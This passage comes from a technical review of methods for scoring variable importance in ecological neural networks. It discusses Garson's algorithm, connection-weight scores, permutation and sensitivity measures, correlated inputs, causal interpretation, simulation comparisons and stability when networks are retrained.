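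Watts and Worner used data on the climate of 459 geographical regions and the presence or absence of four insect pests in each: the green peach aphid, the cabbage aphid, a grain weevil and a fruit fly. The maximum, mean and minimum of 45 climate variables gave 135 inputs. For each species, they trained 1,000 networks and averaged the connection-weight scores. They then took inputs from the top of the ranking until these accounted for 10 per cent of the total absolute score, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent. The smallest sets had four or five inputs and the largest had 85 to 92.

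The selected inputs gave a higher Cohen's kappa than the random ones at all nine sizes for all four species. Kappa is 0 when predictions agree with the observations no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

Watts and Worner calculated kappa on the training data because they wanted to know how the inputs affected learning. Their companion paper, *Using MLP to Determine Abiotic Factors Influencing the Establishment of Insect Pest Species*, shows that performance could be quite different in new regions. For the green peach aphid, the networks using all 135 inputs had an average kappa of 0.69 on the training regions and 0.49 on the test regions. The network that did best in testing scored only 0.37 on regions used for neither training nor selection. Each network had three hidden units and so 408 weights, excluding biases, but was trained on only about 245 regions.

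On training data, the selected inputs would have an advantage even if the climate had no effect on the insects. With 135 independent inputs of pure noise and about 367 regions for training and testing, the correlation between an input and the presence of a species would typically be about 0.04 in size, but the largest of the 135 would be around 0.15. Networks would tend to give large weights to the inputs with the strongest chance correlations. New networks trained on those inputs would then fit the same regions better than networks trained on a random set. The climate data do contain some real information, since kappa stayed above zero on the held-back regions, but the experiment does not show that the high-scoring inputs predict better than random ones in new regions.

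Watts and Worner conclude that the variables their method identified "can be considered to be significant with some confidence". The test compares whole sets of variables, so this conclusion is too strong for individual variables. A set of 92 inputs could perform better than another set because of only ten of its inputs.

In *Do Random Forest-Driven Climate Envelope Models Require Variable Selection?*, Kwon, Choi and Kim (2025) made a similar comparison on held-out data. They used random forests with up to 19 climate variables to model where the spider *Crustulina guttata* lives. They chose sets of two, seven and ten variables, the set of ten partly by importance score, and compared each with 1,000 random sets of the same size. None of the chosen sets did significantly better than the random ones on any of the four measures of performance.

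The two results don't necessarily conflict. Watts and Worner compared averages over many networks, so a small but consistent advantage could be significant. Kwon and colleagues examined whether a chosen set stood out from the spread of the random sets, which is a much harder test to pass. There was also little room for improvement, because the random sets of seven already had an average AUC of 0.99. This means that a site with the spider received a higher prediction than a background site 99 per cent of the time. Climate variables overlap so much that almost any seven of them may carry most of the information. The study covered one spider and used a different kind of model, so it can't settle the matter for neural networks, but it shows why Watts and Worner's comparison needs repeating on new regions.

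### Limiting perturbations to plausible habitats

In their Italian study of fish species richness, Franceschini and colleagues (2019) tried to improve a method instead of ranking several. They used 368 river sites surveyed between 2009 and 2014, half for training, a quarter for deciding when to stop training and a quarter for testing. The network had 27 inputs, eight hidden units and one output. Its $R^2$ was 0.77 on the training and stopping data and 0.68 on the test data, so it is a reasonable model to interpret.

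To avoid impossible rivers, Franceschini and colleagues limit each perturbation to values found at similar sites. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one variable, and measure how far each test site is from every other test site on the remaining 26 scaled variables.
2. For each site, keep as neighbours the sites in the lowest quarter of its range of distances.
3. Find the lowest and highest values of the chosen variable among the neighbours.
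4. Give the site five values within these limits, leave its other variables as they were, and compare the predictions with the observed number of species.
5. Do this at every test site and for every variable.

The table shows the four variables whose scores fell most. The third column of figures gives the width of noise that would produce the whole fall by itself. The ordinary noise, from −0.5 to 0.5, has a width of 1.

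| | Error increase, ordinary noise (%) | Error increase, limited to similar sites (%) | Width that would explain the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 101.1 | 17.1 | 0.41 |
| pH | 57.8 | 9.3 | 0.40 |
| Distance from source | 52.7 | 14.5 | 0.52 |
| Area sampled | 38.5 | 10.1 | 0.51 |

The widths assume that responses are close to straight lines, so that the error increase is proportional to the square of the noise range. For steepness, $\sqrt{17.1/101.1} = 0.41$, so narrowing the noise from 9 to 3.7 percentage points of gradient would lower the score from 101.1 to 17.1, even without restricting the noise to plausible habitats. For pH, narrowing it from 4.6 to 1.8 units would be enough.

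So the smaller perturbations could account for the entire fall. Franceschini and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes produce larger errors, but they do not separate this from the effect of removing impossible habitats. They could do so by recording the changes that the constrained method makes to a variable, then applying the same changes to randomly chosen sites. If the error rose by much more than 17.1 per cent for steepness, implausible combinations would account for the difference.

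The change in ranking is more interesting than the fall in scores. Variables that other inputs predict well, such as steepness and pH, vary little among similar sites, so they lose most of their score. The new score therefore gives more weight to the information a variable adds to the others.

The definition of a similar site is debatable, though. A variable coded 0 or 1 can differ by a full unit, so a difference in whether there is a barrier downstream adds about 24 times as much to the squared distance as a 200-metre difference in elevation. Two sites may count as neighbours because both have a barrier, even if one is much higher. With 26 variables to match and only 92 test sites, some implausible combinations are likely to remain.

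Franceschini and colleagues say that they could not validate the new ranking because the true importance is unknown. They trained a smaller network on the six variables whose constrained scores exceeded 10 per cent, and its test $R^2$ was 0.44. Each of the other 21 variables looked minor on its own, but leaving them all out reduced the explained variation by about a third. As a partial check, they could have trained another network on the six variables ranked highest under ordinary noise and compared the two networks on the test sites.

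### How correlated inputs share the credit

Most of these difficulties arise because habitat variables are correlated. Suppose that two inputs have the same scaled value at every site in a survey. Any formula of the form

$$\hat{y} = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

then makes the same predictions at those sites, whatever the value of $a$. The data cannot determine $a$, so it depends on the starting weights and the training procedure. If $a$ is 0.5, the inputs share the credit equally. If $a$ is 1, only $x_1$ appears to matter. If $a$ is 6, the formula is $6x_1 - 5x_2$, and both appear very important. The rise in error from adding noise to $x_1$ is proportional to $a^2$, so it is 144 times as large in the last case as in the first. Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but when they are close, noisy data leave $a$ poorly determined.

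A strong variable can also fall in the ranking when the network shares its effect among correlated inputs. Suppose autumn temperature has an effect of 3, divided equally among the maximum, mean and minimum, and an uncorrelated variable has an effect of 2. Shuffling one version of temperature raises the error by 2, shuffling the other variable raises it by 8, and shuffling all three versions of temperature together raises it by 18 if they are nearly identical. Watts and Worner note that the mean is highly correlated with the maximum and minimum in their data, so scores for whole climate variables would have been more informative than scores for 135 separate inputs.

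Conversely, an input with no effect of its own can receive a score. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) works through the problem for permutation importance in linear models. For two inputs with a standard deviation of 1, where only the first affects the outcome, the expected score of the second is

$$\mathrm{PI}_2 = 2\,\hat\beta_2\,(\beta_1-\hat\beta_1)\,\rho$$

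Here $\beta_1$ is the true coefficient of the first input, $\hat\beta_1$ and $\hat\beta_2$ are the fitted coefficients, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs. If trout respond only to temperature, with a true coefficient of 1, the fitted coefficients might be 0.8 for temperature and −0.2 for altitude. With a correlation of −0.8, the importance score is then 0.064 for altitude and 1.34 for temperature. Adding test sites does not shrink altitude's small score, because the error is in the fitted model, but it does make the score look more significant.

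When inputs are correlated, these methods also rely on predictions for habitats that nobody has surveyed. In the formula with $a$, changing $x_1$ alone creates sites where the two inputs differ, and the value of $a$ affects predictions only at those sites. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation-based tools mislead when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. A linear model continues in a straight line beyond the data, but a neural network can do almost anything there, and its error on real sites doesn't show how reliable those predictions are.

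Keeping to plausible values reduces this problem but changes what the score means. In the earlier model $\hat{y} = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, shuffling $x_1$ only among sites with the same $x_2$ raises the error by 0.38 instead of 2. This is exactly twice the 0.19 increase from removing $x_1$ and retraining. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes the same connection between conditional shuffling and retraining. It warns that such conditional methods can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated inputs and, with many inputs, may still require extrapolation. Franceschini and colleagues' method is closely related, so a low constrained score for pH does not show that the fish are indifferent to pH, because other variables may carry the same information.

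Location is another source of correlation, because a variable that changes gradually across a map will resemble many others that do the same, including unmeasured causes. Dumelle (2026), in *Interpreting random forests and navigating illusions of importance in spatial data*, compared random forests with and without an allowance for spatial dependence, using simulated data and 1,061 North American river catchments. Allowing for spatial dependence could improve the predictions, and it shifted importance towards variables with more meaningful relationships to the response. Neural networks fitted to river surveys may well have the same problem, since ordinary training does not account for where the sites are.

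### Importance is not the same as cause

Ecologists often want to use the scores to find causes. In their 2018 paper on a small freshwater fish, Franceschini and colleagues suggest that the results can help "to infer potential causal relationships". Arranz, Mac Nally and García‐Berthou say in *Variable Importance Measures Suggest Paramount Influence of Human Economics on Alien‐Species Introductions* (2025) that identifying the most influential predictors enables better environmental policy. But an economic variable could score highly because wealthy countries trade more or because they employ more people to record alien species, and these explanations have very different implications for policy.

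In the Italian study, for example, the area sampled was one of the six most important variables in the constrained analysis. Surveyors tend to find more species when they cover more of a river, and in this study they covered more area in wider rivers because the length of each survey depended on the channel's width. The area sampled helps predict the number of species recorded, but it does not affect how many species live in the river.

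Even a real cause can have a score of zero. Suppose that altitude affects trout only by lowering the water temperature, with the same correlation of −0.8. The slope for altitude is then zero in a network that includes temperature and has learned the relationship correctly, but −0.8 in a network that leaves temperature out. Both networks are correct, and altitude has the same effect on the river in both cases, so the score depends on which other variables the ecologist included.

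A variable can also score highly without being a cause. Sewage raises ammonium, which can harm freshwater animals directly, but it also brings other pollutants. If an unmeasured pollutant did most of the damage to the Belgian shrimps, ammonium would still predict their abundance well, but removing only the ammonium would help them much less than the network predicts. More data from the same rivers would not reveal the mistake as long as the pollutants continued to rise and fall together.

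Recent work in ecology and biology is generally cautious about interpreting variable importance causally. *Ensemble Species Distribution Modeling of Climate Change Impacts*, a 2025 study of endangered amphibians and reptiles in South Korea, notes that correlated predictors can change each other's contributions without changing predictive performance. It defends keeping such predictors if they make ecological sense, provided that no one treats their contributions as strictly causal. *From Prediction to Mechanism*, a 2026 review of research on plants and their microbes, holds that importance scores explain how a model makes predictions, not how a biological system works. It cites a benchmark in which recording microbes as present or absent, instead of by abundance, changed about half of the top 25 predictors, although predictive performance could remain similar. Cipriano, Noce and colleagues,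 in *Algorithms going wild* (2025), call for building causal inference into the models.

Nichols and Cooch (2025) take an opposing view in *Predictive models are indeed useful for causal inference*, defending predictive models against ecologists who favour structural causal models, which state explicitly which variables affect which. The two positions are compatible if the predictions concern deliberate changes. If a network predicts more fish species after a downstream barrier is removed, a river manager can test the prediction by removing barriers at some randomly chosen sites and leaving them in place at others. If the number of species rises by about the predicted amount where barriers were removed and stays the same where they were left, that is good evidence for a causal effect, whereas a high importance score for barriers could at most suggest running the experiment.

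## Trials on simulated data, where the true importance is known

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equation that produces the response, so they can check a method's ranking of the inputs against the true one. In ecologists' best-known trial of this kind, published in 2004, one method clearly did best. Other methods often did better in later trials with curved responses, interactions or correlated inputs.

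### The 2004 comparison

Olden and colleagues responded to the comparison of methods on trout-nest data with a Monte Carlo simulation. They generated random data from known relationships and measured how closely each method's ranking of the inputs matched the true ranking.

The connection-weight score had an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Garson's algorithm did worst. Only the connection-weight score consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The other methods identified only the first few important inputs or none. Olden and colleagues concluded that their results could be generalised to other data.

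That conclusion is doubtful, because the result suggests that the simulated relationships were linear, or at least always rising or always falling. If an important input had a U-shaped effect, or acted mainly through an interaction, its positive and negative paths could cancel, and a signed sum would be unlikely to rank it correctly so consistently. Linear or one-directional relationships favour the connection-weight score, which equals a regression coefficient when the hidden units are linear.

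Linear data can also mislead Garson's algorithm badly. Suppose the response equals $x_1$ and has nothing to do with $x_2$. A network with two straight-line hidden units can represent this as

$$\hat{y} = (2x_1 + 3x_2) + (-x_1 - 3x_2) = x_1$$

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-weight score | 1 | 0 |
| Garson's algorithm (%) | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| Relevance (%) | 22 | 78 |

The two paths from $x_2$ cancel exactly, so they do not affect the prediction error, and ordinary training need not remove them. The connection-weight score is unaffected by them, but Garson's algorithm and relevance both rank this useless input first. A network with tanh hidden units can behave almost the same way if the weights into the units are small and the weights out of them are large.

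The 2004 result is therefore a good reason to distrust Garson's algorithm when the response is close to linear, but much weaker evidence for using the connection-weight score on ecological data in general. The score is most reliable when relationships are linear, but an ecologist could then fit a linear regression and read the coefficients directly.

### A time series with twelve useless inputs

Kingston and colleagues had already tested the connection-weight score on a linear problem in 2003, as part of their randomisation procedure. They generated a time series in which each value depends on the values one, four and nine steps earlier:

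$$x_t = 0.3\,x_{t-1} - 0.6\,x_{t-4} - 0.5\,x_{t-9} + \varepsilon_t$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network's inputs were the previous 15 values, or lags, 12 of which were useless. It started with five hidden units, although a linear process needs none.

They ran their repeated cycle of testing, pruning and retraining once with backpropagation and once with shuffled complex evolution, a training method that searches from many random starting points at once. Both versions ended with lags 1, 4 and 9 and no hidden units, after seven rounds with backpropagation and four with shuffled complex evolution. The final networks' prediction errors, measured against noise-free data, were 0.125 with backpropagation and 0.100 with shuffled complex evolution.

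The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single time series, so it can't show how often the procedure would keep an irrelevant lag or drop a relevant one.

Kingston and colleagues also compared the final network from shuffled complex evolution with the network left after the first round, which still had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. The table gives the connection-weight scores and, in the last row, the errors for the data with noise.

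| | True coefficient | Final network, 3 inputs | Earlier network, 15 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Lag 4 | −0.6 | −0.68 | −1.34 |
| Lag 9 | −0.5 | −0.56 | −0.99 |
| Lag 12 | 0 | removed | 3.50 |
| Lag 13 | 0 | removed | 3.53 |
| The other ten lags | 0 | removed | −0.39 to 0.47 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

The final network's scores are close to the true coefficients. The earlier network's two largest scores are for lags 12 and 13, which have no direct effect on the series. Yet its error is slightly lower than the final network's, and the two networks' predictions almost coincide on a plot.

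The errors are so similar because they consist almost entirely of noise. The equation gives the series a standard deviation of about 1.73. An error of 0.54 is too low for the original units, so the series was probably standardised. On that scale, even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.58 on new data because of the noise. A model whose own mistakes averaged 0.1 would have an error of 0.59, which is hard to distinguish from a perfect model's.

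Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, and that this was visible in its weights but not in its error. The weights were a useful warning, but they greatly exaggerated the problem. If the hidden units were linear and the series was standardised, an increase of one standard deviation in lag 12 would raise the prediction by 3.5 standard deviations, and a network that behaved this way could not have an error of 0.54. The paths from lags 12 and 13 must therefore have passed mainly through flat parts of the hidden units' curves. So even on data from a linear process, the connection-weight score can rank useless inputs first if the network has unnecessary hidden units.

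### A U-shaped response

The NeuralSens paper by Pizarroso and colleagues includes a simulated example with a curved response:

$$Y = X_1^2 - 0.5\,X_2 + 0.1\,\varepsilon$$

The three inputs and the noise all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $X_3$ has no effect. A network with ten hidden units was trained on these data. The true slope for $X_1$ is $2X_1$, so a perfect network would give $X_1$ a mean slope of 0 and a root mean square slope of 2.

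| | Mean slope, network | Mean slope, true | Root mean square slope, network | Root mean square slope, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | −0.005 | 0 | 1.945 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | −0.486 | −0.5 | 0.490 | 0.5 |
| $X_3$ | −0.003 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |

Judged by the mean slope alone, $X_1$ looks as irrelevant as $X_3$, because its positive and negative slopes cancel. The root mean square slope correctly ranks $X_1$ first, at about four times the value for $X_2$. The standard deviation of the slopes for $X_1$, also 1.945, shows that its slope varies.

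A signed weight sum is even less informative about $X_1$ than the mean slope. Here are two networks that both approximate $x_1^2$ with tanh hidden units:

$$\hat{y}_P = 150 + 129.9\,\tanh(0.1x_1 - 0.6585) + 129.9\,\tanh(-0.1x_1 - 0.6585)$$

$$\hat{y}_Q = 150 + 259.8\,\tanh(0.1x_1 - 0.6585) - 1732\,\tanh(0.01x_1)$$

Both networks predict 3.95 when $x_1$ is 2 or −2, where the true value is 4. Between those points their predictions differ by at most about 0.01. But the path weights in the first network are 13 and −13, so its connection-weight score is zero. Those in the second are 26 and −17.3, so its score is 8.7. Replacing $x_1$ with $-x_1$ in the second network gives a third network with a score of −8.7 and practically the same predictions.

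The score differs because the two hidden units in the second network have different slopes at $x_1 = 0$, 0.67 for the first and 1 for the second. The paths cancel once each is multiplied by its slope, but the connection-weight score leaves the slopes out. So for a U-shaped response, the score can be positive, negative or zero, and its sign and size need not reflect anything in the data.

### Did the 2004 ranking hold?

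Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most comparisons of the methods shared the same methodological shortcomings, and designed a simulation to avoid them. Garson's algorithm was preferable to the connection-weight score in every simulated sample, which reversed the main result of the 2004 comparison published in the same journal.

Fischer was interested in the nonlinear function that a network learns. Nonlinearity may explain the reversal, since an input's strong paths can have opposite signs and cancel out in a signed sum. But Garson's algorithm isn't reliable in general either, as shown by the earlier example in which it assigns 67.5 per cent of the importance to a useless input.

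Both scores made mistakes in a simulation by Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*. They generated 500 observations from a standard test function with a curve and an interaction:

$$Y = 5x_5 + 10x_4 + 20\big(x_3-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + \varepsilon$$

The data had ten independent inputs between 0 and 1, of which the last five had no effect on the output. Garson's algorithm ranked the irrelevant input $x_8$ above $x_5$, and the connection-weight score ranked the irrelevant $x_{10}$ above $x_2$. A poor fit is unlikely to explain these errors, because the network, which had eight hidden units, had a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.94.

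Greenwell and colleagues proposed a score that ranked the five real inputs above the five useless ones. To calculate it, they set one input to the same value in every observation, leave the other inputs as they are, and average the predictions. Repeating this for different values gives an average response curve, known as a partial dependence plot. The importance score is the standard deviation of the curve's height, so a flat curve scores zero.

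This works well for the test function but can fail when an interaction reverses the direction of an effect. In the three-input example network, the hump and the trough in the response to $x_1$ cancel if they are equally common, so $x_1$ scores zero. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge that average curves can mislead when interactions are strong, so they also measure how much one input's score changes with the value of another. In their simulation, this measure correctly identified $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the interacting pair.

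*A State-Based Sensitivity Analysis for Distinguishing the Global Importance of Predictor Variables*, by Ardjmand, Millie and colleagues (2016), addresses the difficulty of correlated inputs. Their method varies all the inputs at once over their ranges and uses regression to estimate the importance of each. On simulated data with correlated inputs, it described the relationships more accurately than the connection-weight score or a sensitivity analysis that changed one input at a time.

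The evidence on shuffling inputs is mixed. Kemp and colleagues had good results even with collinear inputs, but *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* reports a failure in a simulation where the response had known coefficients and ten networks were each trained on 2,000 observations. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked both above three others that should have ranked at least as high, and often above an input with a larger coefficient. Linear models fitted to the same data ranked the inputs correctly, so the misranking came from combining flexible networks with correlated inputs.

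*Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks* (2021) describes a simulation in which adding interactions between inputs had a negligible effect on the rankings from all the methods. The task was to rank eight whole blocks of 32 inputs each. This test was easier than ranking single inputs, because it excluded networks with an $R^2$ below 0.8 and counted two blocks as tied unless their scores differed significantly.

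Together, these trials do not support the 2004 ranking as a general rule. They also do not show which method is best, partly because researchers often test a method they proposed themselves. Kemp, Greenwell and Ardjmand, each with colleagues, found that their own method did best or at least as well as its rivals, and Olden had helped to introduce the connection-weight score to ecology. The results may be correct, but a researcher who designs both the method and the data can easily choose data that suit the method. Fischer's result is useful partly because it favours a much older method.

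### Why interacting inputs have no single true importance

These trials assume that the equation used to simulate the data determines how important each input is. This assumption fails when inputs interact, but it is reasonable if the response is a linear function of independent inputs on the same scale, because the sizes of the coefficients then give the ranking.

Suppose that $Y = x_1 x_2$, and that the inputs are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Knowing only $x_1$ does not improve the prediction of $Y$, because $x_2$ has a mean of 0 whatever the value of $x_1$. The same is true of $x_2$, while knowing both inputs gives $Y$ exactly. So $x_1$ explains none of the variation in $Y$ by itself, but removing it from the full model loses all of the explained variation. Both figures are correct, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one as the true importance.

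Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance*, similarly observe that an input to a neural network is rarely important on its own. One response is to score groups of inputs as well as single ones. *Nonparametric Variable Importance Using an Augmented Neural Network with Multi-Task Learning* shows how to estimate the importance of many groups with one network, and defines importance by the process that generated the data instead of by the fitted model. For the product $x_1 x_2$, the share of variation explained would be 0 for each input alone and 100 per cent for the pair. This describes the interaction correctly, but it takes three numbers and still does not divide the importance between the two inputs.

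The importance of an input also depends on where the data come from. If the mean of $x_2$ is 3 instead of 0, with the same equation and standard deviations, $x_1$ alone accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in $Y$, and $x_2$ alone still accounts for none. Two ecologists could therefore survey different rivers where the same equation holds and correctly report very different importances.

The same dependence appears in the test function used by Greenwell and colleagues, who show by simulation that the importance of $x_1$ varies strongly with $x_2$. When $x_2$ is 0, changing $x_1$ has no effect. The standard deviation of the response to $x_1$ is 0.9 when $x_2$ is 0.1 and 3.1 when $x_2$ is 0.5. Any single score for $x_1$ has to average over these cases in some way.

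There are many ways to average, and they can give different rankings. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, warn that a single score can hide an input that matters only in one region of the data. They calculate a whole family of averages of the slopes $s_i(n)$ instead:

$$M_\alpha = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |s_i(n)|^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

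When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the mean absolute slope, and when $\alpha$ is 2, the root mean square slope. As $\alpha$ increases further, it approaches the largest slope at any site. Suppose one input has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, and another has a slope of 3 at 2 per cent of sites and 0 elsewhere. The first ranks higher by mean absolute slope (0.5 against 0.06) and root mean square slope (0.5 against 0.42), but the second ranks higher by largest slope (3 against 0.5). A manager responsible for the few sites where the second input has an effect would want to know about that input, even though it ranks lower on the usual measures.

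Even in a simulation, the correct answer can depend on the choice of importance measure. The table gives exact values for the five real inputs, calculated from the test function's formula, so none of the differences come from a badly trained network.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average curve | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
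| Permutation importance | 13.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Mean slope | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Root mean square slope | 12.3 | 12.3 | 11.5 | 10 | 5 |

$x_4$ is the most important input by the first three measures but the fourth by root mean square slope. The U-shaped input $x_3$ has a mean slope of zero, like the useless inputs, but a higher root mean square slope than $x_4$. Neither input interacts with any other, so a curved response alone can make the ranking depend on the measure. A trial that scores methods against one row of the table will tend to favour methods that measure something similar.

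The connection-weight score ranked $x_{10}$ above $x_2$, and Garson's algorithm ranked $x_8$ above $x_5$. Both orderings are wrong on all four measures of importance, because the useless inputs $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ would score zero on every one, while $x_2$ and $x_5$ score well above zero.

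## Whether an explanation survives retraining and new data

An importance score describes one trained network. Training the same design again on the same sites usually gives different weights. Kingston and colleagues' two time-series networks had almost equal errors but very different importance scores. An ecologist therefore needs to know whether an explanation would change if the network were retrained, and whether the network can predict anything at a river or marsh that was not in the training data.

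### Why retraining gives different weights

Training has to begin with random weights, because hidden units that started with the same weights would receive the same corrections and remain identical. Backpropagation then reduces the error until the weights are close to a minimum, where no small change would reduce it further, or until early stopping ends the training. A network with hidden units usually has many minima, and different starting weights lead to different ones. *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* reports that trained weights depended directly on the starting weights, and that the weights of two independently initialised networks showed no relation.

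Some of these differences, such as renumbered hidden units or reversed signs around a tanh unit, are harmless. Surplus hidden units cause more trouble. Suppose the three-input example network gains a third hidden unit, C:

$$\hat{y} = \tanh(3x_1 + x_2) + \tanh(-3x_1 + x_2 - x_3) + 2\tanh(3x_1 + 10) - 2$$

If $x_1$ stays between −2 and 2, the total at C is at least 4, where tanh is almost flat. C then adds almost exactly 2 at every site and the output bias subtracts 2, so no prediction changes by more than 0.0014. But the connection-weight score of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 6, the highest of the three. Training does little to correct this because each update to C's incoming weights is proportional to the slope of its curve, which is close to zero, so the weights stay roughly where the starting values and the first few steps left them.

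### Two retraining experiments

Beck, in *NeuralNetTools* (2018), examined how connection-weight scores vary with network size and starting weights. According to Pizarroso and colleagues, the scores depend heavily on both. An effect of size is expected because the score is a sum over hidden units, and a larger network has more of them.

Pizarroso and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on slopes, using their simulated data, in which $X_1$ has a U-shaped effect, $X_2$ a linear effect and $X_3$ none. They trained 50 networks from different random starts at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units) and compared the mean, minimum and maximum of each slope summary. When the networks had enough hidden units to predict well, the summaries varied negligibly relative to their size.

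Networks with one hidden unit could not predict well because they can fit only the falling or the rising side of the U-shaped curve. The mean slope for $X_1$ may therefore be negative or positive, depending on the starting weights.

Slopes have an advantage over connection-weight scores because hidden units that hardly affect the predictions usually have little effect on the slopes either. The surplus unit C, for example, changed the connection-weight score of $x_1$ by 6 but changes its slope by at most 0.008.

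### Similar predictions with different slopes

Pizarroso and colleagues make the stronger claim that a network's slopes will be the same regardless of training conditions and structure, as long as it predicts precisely enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because the data were unusually easy. There were at least 1,500 observations of three apparently independent inputs, and noise made up only 0.4 per cent of the variation in the response.

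The claim is also mathematically false, since two curves can be close together and still have different slopes. A hidden unit that contributes $0.05\tanh(40x)$ changes no prediction by more than 0.05, but it adds 2 to the slope at $x=0$. If $x$ is a useless input with a standard normal distribution, this one unit raises its root mean square slope from 0 to 0.23, nearly half the true value for $X_2$ in the simulation. Sparse data make the problem worse, because a curve can pass through a few widely spaced observations with many different slopes.

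Correlated inputs have the same effect even without abrupt steps, because networks can rely on them in different proportions and still make similar predictions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the predictions of $\hat{y} = x_1$ and $\hat{y} = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$ typically differ by 0.07, but the slope for $x_2$ is 0 in the first network and 0.5 in the second.

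Humphrey, Maier and colleagues (2021) provide a counterexample from real data in *Beyond validation*. They forecast the salinity of the River Murray in South Australia 14 days ahead from salinity at two upstream sites, Waikerie and Mannum, and flow at a third. They trained 75 networks, with five random starts at each size from 1 to 15 hidden units, and examined three of the best.

| Hidden units | Weights and biases | Root mean squared error, validation data | $R^2$, validation data |
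|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 66 | 66.7 | 0.929 |
| 5 | 26 | 67.1 | 0.935 |
| 3 | 16 | 67.6 | 0.937 |

The largest network has the lowest error and the smallest has the highest $R^2$, so accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer any of them. Earlier work had found salinity at Waikerie to be the most important input, followed by salinity at Mannum and then flow. Only the network with five hidden units reproduced this order under Garson's algorithm and a modified connection-weight score. Its slopes also matched the river's known behaviour much better than those of the largest network, although the two networks' errors differ by less than 1 per cent. The claim about slopes could still hold only if "precisely enough" means much better than an $R^2$ of 0.93, which few ecological networks reach.

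In a second case, on the cloudiness of treated drinking water, the most accurate of the three selected networks was misleading. It had 99 weights and biases but only 162 training samples. Its profile curves contradicted the expected response to alum, a chemical that clears the water, and some of its predictions were negative, which is impossible for cloudiness. A network with a single hidden unit had a slightly higher error (0.32 against 0.29) but sensible curves.

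Humphrey and colleagues recommend checking whether a network's relationships are plausible as well as whether its predictions are accurate. They trained their networks without early stopping, an ordinary precaution that might have prevented some of the strange curves. The plausibility check suits water treatment, where engineers already know what alum does. In ecology, researchers are often trying to test the expected relationship, and if they choose a network because it shows that relationship, they cannot then use the network as evidence for it.

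### Several starts, averaged scores and weight decay

The simplest precaution is to train the network several times. Özesmi and colleagues ran each design at least five times, using the same set of random seeds for every design, and chose between designs by average performance. They found that changing the learning rate or the range of the starting weights affected accuracy no more than changing the random seed did.

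The analyst can use the same runs to check how stable the importance scores are, by calculating the scores for each network and reporting their mean and spread. This takes little computing time for small networks, but a randomisation test multiplies that time. Averaging over 50 networks for the real data and for each of 999 shuffled datasets means training 50,000 networks.

Averaged scores have a clear meaning if the analyst also averages the networks' predictions. The slope of the average prediction is the average of the slopes. If the output units simply sum their inputs, the combined model's connection-weight score is also the average of the separate scores, because the networks side by side form one large network with smaller output weights. The accuracy to report is then that of the combined model. Networks with large weights can dominate the average. Dividing each network's scores by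 the sum of their absolute values would prevent this, but the average would no longer describe the combined model exactly.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between networks. If half the networks rely on temperature and half on altitude, the averages make both look moderately important, which is true of none of the networks. Plotting the separate scores would show the two groups. The spread between starts also leaves out the uncertainty from having surveyed these sites and not others. All 50 networks may give similar scores because they have learned the same coincidence in the data. Drawing a new bootstrap sample of sites for each training would include this uncertainty, but it would widen the spread and require more computing.

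Weight decay tackles the variation directly by adding a penalty for large weights to the training error:

$$E = \mathrm{MSE} + \lambda \sum_k \theta_k^2$$

Here $\theta_k$ is any weight in the network and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A surplus unit like C now adds to the penalty and does almost nothing to improve the fit, so training tends to shrink its weights. The abrupt step in $0.05\tanh(40x)$ would also incur a large penalty, since its incoming weight alone adds $1600\lambda$.

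The analyst usually chooses the penalty strength, $\lambda$, by trying several values on held-back data. A penalty that is too strong flattens real thresholds and weakens real effects. In a linear model with one standardised input, the penalty reduces a true coefficient of $\beta$ to $\beta/(1+\lambda)$.

Weight decay can make a wrong explanation perfectly repeatable. Suppose the response equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a linear network gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0.52 and $x_2$ one of 0.43. Training reaches these values from every starting point, so the spread between runs is zero. The near-equal split comes from the penalty, which is smaller for two medium weights than for one large one.

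### The c-index

Even a perfectly stable explanation may describe a network that has learned nothing useful about other sites. For networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a nest succeeds, Özesmi and colleagues measure accuracy by the concordance index, or c-index. It is the probability that the network gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen successful nest than to a randomly chosen failed one. With $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures, and ignoring ties,

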